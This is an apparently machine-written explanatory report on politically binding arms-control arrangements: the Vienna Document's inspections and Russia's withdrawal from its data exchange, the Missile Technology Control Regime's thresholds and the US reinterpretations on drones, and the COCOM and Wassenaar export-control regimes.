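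Governments used these rights heavily. Between 1992 and 2012 they carried out an average of 90 inspections and 45 evaluation visits a year, according to a Wikipedia article, *Vienna Document*. The zone had more than 50 participants, each obliged to accept three inspections a year, so states used more than half of the 150 or so inspections available to them annually. In April 2015, a year after it annexed Crimea, Russia invoked the document to send inspectors to Joint Warrior, a NATO exercise off Scotland.

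### Exercises below the threshold

A numerical threshold gives governments a reason to stay just under it. Russia and Belarus declared 12,700 troops for their 2017 Zapad exercise, 300 below the level that would have required them to invite observers from every participating state. Western estimates were several times higher, and the German defence minister spoke of more than 100,000.

The rules count only troops that exercise together under a single operational command, so the gap between these figures does not necessarily mean that anyone lied. Three exercises of 8,000 troops each, held in the same week on neighbouring ranges but under separate commands, involve 24,000 soldiers and require no notice. Outsiders who suspect that the three are really one exercise would have to prove that they share a command, which four inspectors can hardly do in two days.

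The other gap concerns *snap exercises*, which commanders order without warning their own troops. The Stockholm Document exempts these from its 42 days' notice because an army can't test its readiness if it announces the test in advance. The government has to notify other states only when the exercise begins, and has to invite observers only if the exercise lasts more than 72 hours. This exemption allowed Russia to order a snap exercise of about 150,000 troops in its western and central military districts on 26 February 2014 without prior notice to other states. The next day, armed men seized the parliament of Crimea.

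Inspectors could do little where armed men did not recognise the Vienna Document's rules. In March 2014, Ukraine invited military visitors from other participating states under the document, but gunmen at checkpoints kept them out of Crimea. A month later, separatists in the Ukrainian town of Sloviansk captured a German-led team working under the document and held most of its members for about a week.

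### No new edition after 2011

Lower thresholds, larger quotas and a tighter rule on snap exercises would have closed some of these gaps. According to the OSCE, the participants pledged in the 2011 edition to assess the text and reissue it at least every five years. The next edition was therefore due by the end of 2016, but the 2011 edition is still the latest.

von Arx (2012), in *Recent Developments in the Field of Arms Control*, describes the Vienna Document as one of three interlocking arrangements. The other two were treaties: the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), which capped tanks, artillery and aircraft, and the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed observation flights. Talks on two of the three had already stalled by 2011. After 2014, Western governments pressed for a thorough revision of the Vienna Document, while Russia saw no point in giving NATO a better view of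 its forces as long as NATO was building up its own near Russia's borders. Any change needed consensus. The participants later held a special meeting on reissuing the text, and the OSCE's *Journal of the 990th Special Plenary Meeting* lists statements by Britain, the United States, Canada, the European Union, France and Russia.

Even small technical fixes had become hard to make. *The Future of the Vienna Document* (Shakirov 2019) suggested that the participants start with a workshop on military technology, rules for inspectors' use of mobile and GPS devices, and drones as an alternative to manned flights for observing exercises. These proposals are sensible, but they were still only proposals a generation after the Stockholm negotiators had settled the use of dictaphones.

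### Ukraine's questions in 2021 and 2022

In spring 2021 Russia moved large forces towards Ukraine and into Crimea. Ukraine asked for an explanation, received no answer, and on 9 April invoked the unusual-activity procedure to call a meeting for the following day. The Ukrainian government said Russia did not attend. On 22 April Russia announced that the troops had completed a snap exercise and would return to their bases, though much of their equipment stayed behind. Nothing suggests that the meeting caused the withdrawal.

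The second build-up came that winter. In early January 2022 Russia suspended the visits that other states used to check its data, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2023) reports. Moscow cited the pandemic, which was hard to dismiss outright because the rules already excused inspections prevented by *force majeure*. On 11 February Ukraine again asked Russia to explain its troop movements, and Russia did not reply within the required 48 hours. Belarus, which was hosting Russian troops for a joint exercise, replied only that the exercise was below the threshold. The *Vienna Document* article describes both responses. A week earlier, NATO's secretary general had said that he expected 30,000 Russian combat troops in Belarus.

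Ukraine then took the matter to all participants. At their meeting on 18 February, six days before Russia invaded, the American ambassador estimated the Russian forces in and near Ukraine at between 169,000 and 190,000, up from about 100,000 at the end of January.

### The end of the data exchange, and what still operates

Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia refuses to disclose information about its armed forces to OSCE* (2023) reports that on 16 January 2023 Konstantin Gavrilov, the head of Russia's delegation to the military talks in Vienna, wrote in a letter that Russia would not supply data on its forces for that year. The Arms Control Association's *Russia Refuses Annual Vienna Document Data Exchange* (2023) treats this refusal as a de facto suspension.

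According to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Kremlin refuses to disclose military data to OSCE members* (2023), Gavrilov gave two reasons. The Czech Republic had suspended its own commitments towards Russia in July 2022, and Ukraine had said in November that it would not take part in the exchange. Reciprocity had kept the exchange going for three decades, but it now gave each side a reason to stop. Russia, however, had stopped the verification visits and launched the invasion before either the Czech Republic or Ukraine suspended anything. A Russian foreign ministry official later told TASS that Ukraine's military might also use the data. That worry is reasonable for a country at war, and Ukraine had the same one.

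Russia reportedly said that it was not renouncing the Vienna Document itself. By contrast, it stopped applying the CFE Treaty in 2007 and formally gave notice of withdrawal in June 2023, as Gavrilov (2023) told the other delegations in *Statement by Mr. Konstantin Gavrilov*. The legally binding treaty therefore has a clear end date, while the politically binding Vienna Document remains in place on paper with one of its most important participants largely absent. The legal form did not decide whether Russia admitted inspectors in either case.

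In 2026 the Vienna Document is still formally in force for all 57 participants. Parts of it still work between states whose relations the war has not broken. The Czech suspension, for example, applied only to Russia. In September 2025 American officers watched part of a Russian-Belarusian exercise in Belarus, at the invitation of the government in Minsk. But nobody can use the document to check Russian forces, which was its main purpose for most participants. Experts at a parliamentary hearing in Berlin in September 2026 agreed that the OSCE's arms control instruments were idle and needed to be modernised and used (Deutscher Bundestag's *Experten befürworten eine Stärkung der OSZE als Dialogforum* (2026)). One of them, Wolfgang Zellner, wanted willing states to begin planning at once, without waiting for consensus.

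OSCE Secretary General Feridun Sinirlioğlu has proposed a broader reform. According to Vindobona's *OSCE Security Conference in Vienna Seeks New Approaches to Arms Control* (2026), he wants governments to rely less on numerical parity and to replace the exchange of old data with a continuously updated common picture of military activity. This would address the threshold problem because there would be no set number for states to stay below. It would also require Russia to share far more than the yearly lists it now withholds.

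### What inspection achieved

When the Stockholm Document was new, the article *Accord at Stockholm* claimed that no state could mass its forces, for whatever purpose, without prompt accountability and compulsory inspection. Russia did so in 2014 and 2022. The document did require states to admit inspectors, but that requirement was only politically binding, so a government willing to break its promise on force could also break its promise on inspection.

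Inspection did not uncover the build-up of 2022 either; satellites and intelligence services did. Under the Vienna Document, Russia also faced a specific question with a deadline, and it failed to answer. Such silence is useful evidence, because a state that is only holding an exercise can easily show this by letting inspectors in. Russia's silence helped Ukraine's partners argue before the invasion that the danger was real, but it gave them no way to prevent the attack. In return, the document let them withhold only access to their own forces, which mattered very little to a government that had decided on war.

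The record looks better for the years when no participant was planning an attack. Thousands of visits let officers see that their neighbours' forces roughly matched what had been declared. The effect on behaviour is hard to judge, because most European armies were shrinking in the 1990s anyway, and no one can observe the wars that misunderstanding might have caused without the visits. The strongest evidence that governments valued the system is that they kept paying for it, and that Russia was still claiming its right to inspect NATO exercises in 2015.

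## The Missile Technology Control Regime

Unlike the Vienna Document, which relied on foreign officers to check whether governments complied, the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) has no inspectors. Its members agree on a list of missile technology and guidelines for exporting it, and each applies them through its own export law. The commitment between governments is only politically binding, but a company that ships a listed rocket engine without a licence breaks its own country's law. The arrangement has lasted since 1987, and its sharpest recent dispute is about whether one member may decide alone what the rules cover.

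### Where the thresholds came from

Between 1978 and 1980 South Korea, Taiwan and Libya tested missiles, and India launched a satellite. The Soviet Union was selling its Scud missiles across the Middle East. In November 1982 the Reagan administration adopted a policy of hindering the spread of missiles that could carry nuclear weapons. It then negotiated in secret with the rest of the Group of Seven (Canada, France, West Germany, Italy, Japan and Britain), and the seven governments announced the regime on 16 April 1987.

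*A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR* (2025), an essay by Tom Karako for the Washington think tank CSIS, reprints an account of how American officials chose the regime's main payload and range thresholds. A Pentagon working group that met in June 1983 settled on a payload of 500 kilograms because a nuclear weapons laboratory had estimated that the lightest warhead a new nuclear state was likely to build would weigh between 450 and 1,000 kilograms. The group based the range on Korea, the most compact place where such missiles might spread. A missile stationed well behind the front line there and aimed well beyond it would need to fly about 300 kilometres.

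The thresholds therefore describe a crude nuclear missile of the 1980s. In 1987 the Scud was the only widely sold ballistic missile that exceeded them. The members later extended the regime's purpose to chemical and biological weapons and to terrorism, but they still use the same two thresholds to identify the most sensitive items.

### One export request, from application to decision

The control list, called the annex, has two parts. Category I covers complete rockets and drones that can carry at least 500 kilograms over at least 300 kilometres, and their major parts, such as rocket stages and guidance sets. It includes cruise missiles, space launchers and reconnaissance drones. Category II is a much longer list of propellants, instruments, materials and test equipment, most of which also have civilian uses. It also includes complete systems that reach 300 kilometres with a smaller payload.

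Suppose that a company in a member state wants to sell a large reconnaissance drone to a country outside the regime. The drone can carry 600 kilograms over 2,000 kilometres. Under the MTCR's *Guidelines for Transfer*, the request would go as follows:

1. Licensing officials look up the drone in the annex. It exceeds both thresholds, so it belongs to Category I.
2. They start from a "strong presumption" that they will refuse. This applies whatever the buyer's purpose, so a plan to use the drone for border patrols does not remove it.
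3. They weigh six factors: the risk of spreading weapons of mass destruction, the buyer's missile and space programmes, how much the drone could contribute to a delivery system, its likely end use, any relevant international agreements, and the danger that terrorists might obtain it.
4. If they conclude that this is one of the "rare occasions" for approval, their government must obtain binding undertakings from the buyer's government. The buyer may not change the drone's use, modify it, copy it or pass it on without consent. The exporting government also takes responsibility for making sure that the buyer keeps to the stated use.
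5. The exporting government decides alone. The other members have no vote.
6. If it refuses, it informs the other members. Under a "no undercut" policy, they are supposed to refuse the same sale.

If the drone could carry only 400 kilograms, it would fall into Category II. Officials would weigh the same factors, but with no presumption against the sale unless they judged that the buyer wanted the drone to deliver weapons of mass destruction. If the buyer also wanted a factory to build Category I drones, officials would have to refuse the factory. Under a "catch-all" rule, governments must also require a licence for unlisted parts once they have warned the exporter that the parts may be meant for weapons of mass destruction.

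The no-undercut policy reduces the temptation to cheat, because refusing a sale is easier when no other member will take the order, but it does not restrain competitors outside the regime. The fourth step is unusual for a political commitment because it requires the buyer's government to give a firmer undertaking than the members have given one another.

### Yearly meetings and a French point of contact

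The members hold a plenary once a year, usually in October, and make every decision by consensus, including changes to the annex and the admission of new members. Groups of experts on technology, on licensing and enforcement, and on intelligence meet in the same week. *The MTCR at a Crossroads*, a 2022 study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), describes how members brief one another on foreign missile programmes and attempts to buy parts illegally, sometimes sharing highly classified material.

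Unlike the Wassenaar Arrangement on conventional arms, the MTCR has no permanent staff. Since 1990 the French foreign ministry has served as its point of contact. The ministry keeps the record of decisions, runs a protected database in which members share licence refusals and other information, and hosts meetings in Paris between plenaries. Before the pandemic, it held these meetings every month, mostly for staff from the members' embassies.

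This costs little, and there is no common budget for a member to block, as Russia could in the OSCE. But the regime depends on volunteers to chair it, and none came forward for 2010/11 or 2018/19. Without a chair, no one hosts a plenary, so proposals for the annex pile up. At the 2019 plenary in Auckland, the members had to review everything since their meeting in Dublin two years earlier (MTCR, *32nd Plenary Meeting, Auckland, New Zealand, October 7-11, 2019*, 2019).

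Members discuss in confidence how they apply the guidelines, and no outside body checks their licensing decisions. The regime's strongest part is its technical work. According to the Arms Control Association's *Revitalizing the Missile Technology Control Regime*, limiting membership to the most significant states allows the expert groups to work in great detail, and some of the world's most knowledgeable missile specialists keep the annex up to date.

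### What gave the promise force

Much of the regime's force comes from domestic law. In the United States, the Arms Export Control Act requires the Secretary of State to keep a list of all annex items that the separate controls on civilian technology do not cover. The European Union includes the annex in its control list, which many countries outside the regime have copied. In 2004 the UN Security Council obliged all states to maintain effective export controls. This gave governments a legal reason to look for a ready-made list, though it did not impose the MTCR's rules.

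The commitment thus becomes an instruction to officials, as Schachter described. It is part of a licensing system with trained staff and criminal penalties, so it survives most changes of minister. Its weakness is that a government can change its licensing policy without asking the other members.

American law also applies to foreigners who never made the promise. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *MTCR Fact Sheet* (2020) refers to a 1990 statute that directs the president to penalise foreign companies that help certain missile programmes with items from the annex, although he can waive the penalties. An early test came after China agreed in 1992 to follow the guidelines. In May 1993 American officials accused it of breaking that pledge, and in August the United States cut off some high-technology exports. China adopted formal missile export controls in 2002 and applied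 to join the regime in 2004. SIPRI links this shift to American pressure and sanctions, but also to China's growing role in the world economy.

Membership also has benefits. Members receive intelligence, take part in writing the annex and can block other applicants. They have no right to buy one another's technology, but many exporting governments consider membership when deciding on export licences. India criticised the regime for years before joining in 2016. Its officials expected easier access to missile technology and wanted to strengthen their case for joining the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a similar arrangement for nuclear exports, where China was blocking India's entry. Joining the MTCR also gave India a veto over China's application to that regime.

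### Condor II and other abandoned programmes

Supporters of the regime most often cite the case of the Condor II, an Argentine missile. Argentina worked on it with Egypt and Iraq in the 1980s, aiming for a range of about 1,000 kilometres, and obtained technology from several Western countries. The discovery of these purchases alarmed the members and, along with the growing number of other missile programmes, led them to admit many more suppliers in the early 1990s.

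President Carlos Menem's government then cancelled the missile, and Argentina joined the regime in 1993. Export controls probably mattered because the programme depended on imports, so refusals could delay it and raise its cost. The regime also gave Argentina something respectable to join once it had stopped. But there were other pressures to cancel. Argentina was short of money, Menem wanted close relations with Washington, and American diplomats pressed him hard to give up the missile. Iraq, a main partner, came under a UN embargo after it invaded Kuwait in 1990. The programme might therefore have ended even without the regime. By 2011 Argentina chaired the MTCR and hosted its plenary (*25th Plenary Meeting, Buenos Aires, Argentina, 11-15 April 2011*, 2011).

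South Africa and Brazil also shelved missile or space launcher programmes and later became members, though Brazil had once strongly opposed the regime. South Africa had recently given up its nuclear weapons, which removed much of its reason for having a long-range missile. Poland and the Czech Republic destroyed ballistic missiles partly to improve their chances of joining, according to doc.surf's *Missile Technology Control Regime*, a copy of an encyclopedia article. If that is right, the offer of membership influenced states that already had missiles, which refusing exports could not have done.

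Karako credits the regime with stopping or reversing Scud-like programmes "from Iraq to South Africa to Brazil". Iraq is a poor example, because a war and UN inspectors did far more there than export guidelines. He makes a stronger point about the thresholds in CSIS's panel discussion *MTCR Reform* (2025), where he recalled that the MTCR's limits were the basis for deciding which missiles Libya could keep under its 2004 disarmament agreement. Governments had begun to use the two numbers, originally meant for export licensing, as a general standard for which missiles were acceptable.

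### Suppliers outside the regime and vetoes inside it

Clingendael's *The MTCR at 30* (2017), a Dutch policy brief, points out that the regime did not stop Iran, North Korea, Pakistan or Syria from advancing their missile programmes. Export controls work best against countries that depend on the members' industries, and these four could buy elsewhere or build their own. Between 1987 and 2021, thirteen states exported new missiles with a range above 280 kilometres, and five of them (China, Iran, Israel, Libya and North Korea) were outside the regime. Iran and North Korea have since supplied missiles or drones to Russia, which is a member.

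Bringing in more suppliers has been difficult because any member can block an applicant. After Bulgaria's admission in 2004, Russia refused to approve any member of the European Union or NATO, and at least nine EU states have applied since. The United States and others opposed admitting China because they considered its export controls too weak. Turkey has long blocked Cyprus, and Italy held up India's application over the arrest of two Italian servicemen. In 2014 the members created a formal status for countries that follow the guidelines without joining. By 2022 only Estonia, Latvia and Kazakhstan had taken it up, partly because others saw it as second-class membership.

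Russia held the chair when it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Many members refused to join visits to other countries under a Russian chair, and the members cancelled their spring policy meeting. In early March the Russian chair visited Belarus without any other member. Western governments banned nearly all exports of sensitive civilian technology to Russia, using lists that contained the regime's entire annex, which Russia had helped to write.

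Even so, the technical experts kept working, and the plenary that October adopted some changes to the annex. Delegates told SIPRI that the war had affected the technical talks much less than the political ones. Members can exchange information and discuss technology without a formal decision, so the consensus rule blocks less work in the regime than it did in the OSCE. NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, records another plenary in Rio de Janeiro in October 2023 and an update of the annex in April 2024.

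### The American proposals on drones

The most serious challenge to the rules came from the United States, which had proposed them. In the 1980s few people thought of large drones as a separate class of weapon, and the members put them in the same category as cruise missiles. By the 2010s armed drones such as the American Reaper were taking off from an airfield and returning to it, much as manned aircraft do. The guidelines exempt manned aircraft entirely, even though a fighter can carry a nuclear bomb. American manufacturers wanted to sell large drones to more countries and lobbied for years for looser rules.

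At first the United States tried to change the common text. It presented a paper at the 2017 plenary and a formal proposal to the technical experts in March 2018. The proposal would have moved certain drones below a maximum speed into Category II and defined "cruise missile" so that fast weapons would stay in Category I. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025), an American official said the United States had repeatedly adjusted the proposal in response to other members' concerns. The proposal never won consensus, mainly because Russia opposed it. It also could not go to a plenary in 2018 because no one had volunteered to take over the chair that year.

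On 24 July 2020 the Trump administration applied the idea on its own, announcing that it would treat "a carefully selected subset" of Category I drones with a top speed below 800 kilometres an hour as if they were in Category II. This was a *reinterpretation*, in which a participant stays in the arrangement but changes what it takes a commitment to cover. The annex contains no such speed limit. The Biden administration kept the policy.

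President Biden's officials announced a second change on 7 January 2025, shortly before he left office. Under a memorandum, government agencies were to be more flexible, case by case, about exporting some Category I missiles, drones and space launchers to partners with strong export controls. The change covered a wider range of systems than the 2020 policy but stayed closer to the regime's guidelines. *New Guidance for Missile Technology Exports*, a summary by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, notes that the memorandum kept the presumption of denial, which the guidelines allow a government to overcome on rare occasions, and excluded complete production facilities.

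The third step went further on drones. On 15 September 2025 the State Department said it would review requests to export them much as it reviews requests for manned fighter aircraft, under its general policy on arms sales. The guidelines reserve this treatment for manned aircraft. Officials still consider proliferation risk, but they no longer start from a presumption of refusal.

### Outdated rules or a bad precedent?

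Supporters of these changes argue that the rules no longer fit the market. New Paradigms Forum's *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports*, a defence of the 2020 policy, calls the regime "gravely out of date" for many drones. Karako, writing for CSIS, adds that precise guidance has made missiles and drones useful without nuclear warheads, so a country's interest in them is weak evidence about its nuclear plans. American refusals to sell encouraged industries in Turkey, South Korea and Israel and left room for China, which attaches fewer conditions to its sales.

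Wilson and Swope (2025), in *Missile Technology Control Regime Reform*, argue that part of the problem was how the United States interpreted the regime. American officials, they say, had turned a presumption of denial into a policy of denial, even for close allies, and no other country interpreted the regime so strictly. South Korea, for instance, turned to Russian suppliers for space technology. If Wilson and Swope are right, the United States could have relaxed its practice considerably without reclassifying any drone.

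Critics worry more about what other exporters will do than about any single sale. *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules* (Kimball, 2020) reports the concern that other countries that make missiles and drones will also sidestep the guidelines. Rachel Stohl of the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, said that the decision would let others ignore international restraints and would not win back markets that China and Israel already dominated. Buyers were increasingly interested in smaller drones, which the strict rules do not cover.

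Karako's own example supports her on this last point. He blames the MTCR for Ukraine flying Turkish Bayraktar drones instead of American ones in February 2022. But the Bayraktar TB2 carries only about 150 kilograms, far below the Category I threshold, and Turkey is a member of the regime. American companies could have competed with a drone of that size under the existing rules.

Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, warned more specifically in 2018 that relaxing the rules for drones would later make it easier to justify relaxing them for conventionally armed ballistic and cruise missiles, which armies were also using more and more. The January 2025 memorandum did extend some flexibility to missiles, and a bill in Congress would remove the presumption of denial altogether for NATO members and other close allies. So far the United States has been the main country to build on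 its own precedent, and there is little public evidence of other members citing it to justify their sales. That could change, because a government that wants to sell a doubtful system can now cite the example set by the regime's founder.

The other members said very little in public. SIPRI describes the international response to the 2020 decision as muted. No member seems to have publicly challenged the American plan to supply Australia with Tomahawk cruise missiles, although China, a non-member, did. Several members are American allies, and Britain, France, Germany and Italy have bought Category I drones from the United States. Retaliating by loosening their own controls would also have made little sense, since it would only have helped missiles spread. The members do not appear to have responded formally to the two decisions of 2025, and no plenary is known to have endorsed them. The published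 annex still lists large reconnaissance drones in Category I.

### How far the commitment still holds

The regime remains formally intact. None of its 35 members has left, and they continued to update the control list during the war between Russia and Ukraine, both of which are members. The absence of a treaty may have helped, because the United States could change its practice without withdrawing, and Russia could stay while the other members treated it as an adversary.

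Compliance is harder to judge because licensing files are mostly secret and the guidelines leave each decision to the exporting government. Governments still seem to apply the rules routinely to the engines, materials and instruments that make up most of the annex. But the United States, which makes some of the best-known large drones, no longer applies the strong presumption of denial to their export. HCSS's *Not One Without The Other* (2022), a Dutch policy brief, lists non-compliance by members and the lack of any means of enforcement among the regime's main weaknesses.

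The best evidence that the promise changed what governments did is that manufacturers lobbied for years to loosen it, which they would have had little reason to do if it had cost them nothing. Before 2020 the United States had turned down requests from Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates for large drones, although both were important customers and American companies were eager to sell. The restraint could still end, because successive administrations decided that the lost sales mattered more than the common rule and needed no other member's consent to act on that decision.

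## COCOM and the Wassenaar Arrangement

The MTCR relies on the French foreign ministry and on whichever member volunteers for the chair. Two other export-control groups have had permanent staff, so their records help show what a secretariat adds. The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM) restricted Western sales of strategic goods to communist states from 1949 to 1994. The Wassenaar Arrangement replaced it in 1996 and covers conventional arms and *dual-use* goods, civilian products that also have military uses. Both were set up as political commitments for members to carry out through their own export laws.

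### How COCOM worked

COCOM's founders settled its framework in secret in November 1949, and the committee began work in Paris the following January. They may never have written their agreement down, according to *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised the US Congress. By 1953 COCOM had 15 members: the United States, Canada, Japan and 12 European allies.

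The members kept separate lists of military, nuclear and industrial goods. They argued mostly about the industrial list, which included machine tools and computers. OTA cites an estimate that the embargo covered 285 items in January 1952, during the Korean War, and 118 by July 1958. In the 1970s it covered about 150.

A company that wanted to sell an embargoed computer to a Soviet ministry applied to its own government. If the government supported the sale, it asked COCOM for an exception. National delegates met in Paris every week to consider these requests. They were supposed to decide within 18 days but often took much longer. A single objection blocked the sale. Under the MTCR, by contrast, the exporting government decides alone.

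Members seldom used this veto. Between 1974 and 1977 they considered about 5,300 requests and refused 101, or roughly 2 percent. The United States objected in 30 of the 31 cases refused in 1977. Governments took some of the hardest cases directly to the highest political level instead of to the committee, as Britain did when it first proposed selling Harrier jets to China. A government could also declare a "national interest exception" and export despite a refusal. A State Department official told OTA that members had done this only about 12 times in 30 years. This suggests governments took refusals seriously, though nobody knows how many sales they allowed without asking the committee.

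### Why the allies took part

At first the United States had a great deal of economic leverage. In 1949 it gave western Europe almost $6.3 billion in aid, while western Europe's trade with eastern Europe came to about $1.8 billion. Under an American law, countries that sold restricted goods to communist states risked losing their aid, but Washington never cut anyone off. By 1955 the trade was worth more than the aid. COCOM lasted almost four more decades, so aid can't explain why it lasted as long as it did.

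A shared view of the Soviet threat explains more. Officials in Bonn, Paris and Tokyo told OTA that they would have restricted military exports even without COCOM, though they would probably have relaxed controls on industrial goods. Reciprocity also helped, as it does under the MTCR's no-undercut policy. German and French officials said that companies did some of the monitoring too, watching their foreign rivals for breaches for purely commercial reasons.

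COCOM's informal structure probably helped it survive. German officials thought it would collapse if national parliaments had to ratify it, because governments would have to defend the embargo in public and the French would not acknowledge it. The United States tried to turn it into a treaty in the early 1980s. It dropped the idea after European delegates warned that their parliaments would refuse, according to *Cocom Feuds Over Trade to East Bloc* (Kempe and Lachica, 1984).

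### The office in Paris

COCOM's staff was small. *U.S. Turns Focus On COCOM, Allies Seek Fewer Restrictions*, a January 1988 press report, says that the secretariat compiled and reviewed the lists, but governments made the proposals and decisions. In 1984 the organisation had an annual budget of half a million dollars and worked in an annex without air conditioning at the US embassy. The Pentagon had given COCOM its first photocopier the year before.

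The US National Academies' 1987 *An Assessment of the Multilateral Export Control System* describes two problems at COCOM that a stronger technical staff could have reduced. COCOM had no readily available file of past decisions on exceptions, so governments could not easily check how they had treated similar cases. Smaller members also relied on industry advisers to judge technical questions, which led others to suspect those advisers of gathering commercial intelligence.

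It could not have solved the problem with COCOM's unanimity rule. A National Academies panel thought all members should have to agree before adding an item to the list. But removing an item also required unanimity, so a single government could keep an obsolete product under embargo. Other governments might then accept the rule in Paris and enforce it laxly at home. The panel suggested that some entries expire automatically unless members agreed to renew them.

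### The Toshiba–Kongsberg breach

In 1981 Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of Japan's Toshiba, agreed to sell the Soviet Union four milling machines for about $17 million. They could shape ship propellers 30 feet across, and smoother propellers make submarines quieter. King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) explains how the companies disguised the sale. COCOM barred machine tools that could move a cutter along three or more independent axes. These machines had nine, but Toshiba Machine told the Japanese trade ministry that they were a two-axis model for a civilian plant. Kongsberg, a state-owned Norwegian arms maker, supplied the computer controls and told its government that they were for the simpler machines. As described, the goods did not need an exception from COCOM, and both governments approved the exports. In 1983 Toshiba Machine sold four more machines, disguised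 as drilling equipment.

The CIA's *COCOM Book Cable*, a declassified summary from the early 1980s, calls reliance on voluntary reporting by exporters perhaps the greatest limitation on COCOM's effectiveness. Toshiba Machine shipped its first machines in 1982, and the sale became a public scandal only in 1987, a detection lag of about five years. There are two accounts of how the sale was discovered. In one, an employee of the trading company that had arranged the deal tried to blackmail his colleagues and then contacted COCOM in Paris. In the other, the US Defense Department noticed that Soviet submarines had become quieter. If the first account is right, the Paris office at least gave an informant a place to report the sale, though it had no inspectors to check factories.

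National governments punished the companies. Japan banned Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year, at an estimated cost of more than $100 million, and Norway closed Kongsberg's trading company. A Tokyo court fined Toshiba Machine only $15,000 and gave two executives suspended sentences. The Japanese government also tightened its export law and doubled the number of investigators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tokyo Blasts U.S. Action on Toshiba*. When the US Congress prepared its own sanctions, Japanese officials objected that enforcement was their responsibility. Congress still limited US government purchases from both companies in 1988. It also created sanctions for later serious breaches of COCOM controls, and those sanctions are still in the U.S. Code.

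The breach was part of a wider pattern. Norwegian police found that French, British, Italian and West German companies had sold the Soviet Union 140 milling machines with Kongsberg controls over ten years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway*. These other sales make it hard to say how much of the improvement in Soviet submarines came from Toshiba's machines. Estimates of the damage to the US Navy range from $1 billion to $100 billion, according to King's College London.

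The Los Angeles Times' *Allies to Tighten Export Controls* reported that the members agreed at a meeting in January 1988 to tighten controls and shorten the list of sensitive products. No member responded to the breach by relaxing its own controls. Punishing the companies responsible let governments respond without giving up the arrangement, as punishing a particular leader does in McGillivray and Smith's model.

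### The end of the common adversary

After the Soviet Union collapsed, the members no longer had a reason to embargo the East. On 16 November 1993 all 17 agreed in The Hague to end COCOM, and it closed on 31 March 1994. The members still had their office and procedures, and no quarrel had split them, but they no longer agreed on whom the controls were meant to stop.

COCOM's control lists stayed in use after the committee ended. According to the Wassenaar Arrangement's own history, governments agreed to keep applying the lists through national controls until a successor to COCOM was in place. They began using the new lists on 1 November 1996. In the 31 months between, export controls depended mainly on national licensing officials while working groups negotiated the new arrangement. This suggests that a commitment already built into national law can survive for some time without a joint body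 to administer it.

### What Wassenaar changed

Russia joined the negotiations in September 1995 and became one of Wassenaar's 33 founding members. The first plenary, in April 1996, stopped because members could not agree on everything, and they finished the founding text in July. Wassenaar now has 42 members, including Ukraine but not China.

The Wassenaar Arrangement's members want to prevent "destabilising accumulations" of weapons anywhere in the world, and the arrangement names no target country. They exchange information about arms sales and risky buyers, but each government makes its own licensing decisions. A government may approve a sale that another member has refused, although it is supposed to tell the others if the sale involves the more sensitive dual-use goods.

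| | COCOM | Wassenaar Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Communist states | No named country |
| Decision on exporting a listed item | All members together, for embargoed goods | The exporting government alone |
| Changes to the lists | Unanimity | Consensus |
| Russia's position | Part of the target | Member |
| Staff | Small office in Paris | Secretariat in Vienna |

Governments had thus given up their veto over one another's sales but kept it over the common rules. This was sensible for a group that included former adversaries, since no Western government would have wanted Moscow to decide on its exports. It also left the control lists as the most important thing the members produced together, and any member could block changes to them.

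The members usually hold their plenary in December, and the chair rotates every year, according to NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*. Separate groups deal with general policy, technical questions, and licensing and enforcement. The secretariat supports this work but, unlike the OSCE's, runs no field missions. In August 2026 its head told a conference on the Arms Trade Treaty that Wassenaar held regular discussions with 45 partner countries outside the group and offered a regularly updated collection of 25 best practices and guidelines (Molnár 2026, *General Debate Statement*). He called the control lists a public good because any country can copy them without joining.

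### List changes since 2022

Russia's invasion of Ukraine put two members at war, but meetings continued. The plenary of late 2022 was the first since 2019, because of the pandemic. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2022 Outcomes* (2022) reported only that work on the lists had "progressed". The chairs of the next three plenaries all said the lists "were updated and improved", a phrase that does not show how much changed.

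The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) gives more detail on the meeting of 3–4 December 2025. Members revised entries on lasers, cameras, seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and ceramic composites. They removed certain temperature sensors and underwater vision systems, which they no longer considered militarily significant. They also updated their advice to exporters and kept up technical contacts with the MTCR and the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The chair did not mention the war in Ukraine. He announced the officers for 2026, with South Korea in the chair, and said that the next plenary, in Vienna in December 2026, would mark the arrangement's 30th anniversary.

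The changes he listed did not include quantum computers or advanced chips. In a 2024 white paper, the European Commission referred to reports that Russia had blocked controls on emerging technologies, according to the National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026). The negotiations are confidential, so outsiders cannot check how many proposals Russia stopped or whether other members also objected.

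Russia has a reason to resist new entries on Wassenaar's control lists. The European Union bans exports to Russia of everything on its own dual-use list, and it normally copies Wassenaar's decisions into that list. If Russia agreed to control a new product, it would usually be extending an embargo against itself. It has less reason to resist when members relax old rules, and several of the changes that the EU recently adopted from the international regimes loosened controls. For example, the power above which many industrial lasers need a licence doubled from one to two kilowatts.

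### Controls outside the consensus

Governments that wanted stricter rules adopted them separately. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and in 2023 Japan and the Netherlands restricted some chipmaking equipment. The EU found this harder because its law allows additions to the common list only if they reflect international commitments its member states have accepted. On 23 May 2025 the member states confirmed such commitments themselves, and the Commission then created a "500 series" of EU-only entries for quantum computers and very powerful chips.

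A second group of entries took effect on 20 November 2026. The EU already controlled chips with a total processing performance (a measure of peak computing power) of at least 6,000. It now also controls data-centre chips that score between 1,600 and 6,000 if their performance density, which is the score divided by the area of the chip's advanced logic in square millimetres, is at least 5.92. A data-centre chip that scores 3,000 is therefore controlled if it has 500 square millimetres of such logic, which gives a density of 6, but not if it has 600, which gives a density of 5.

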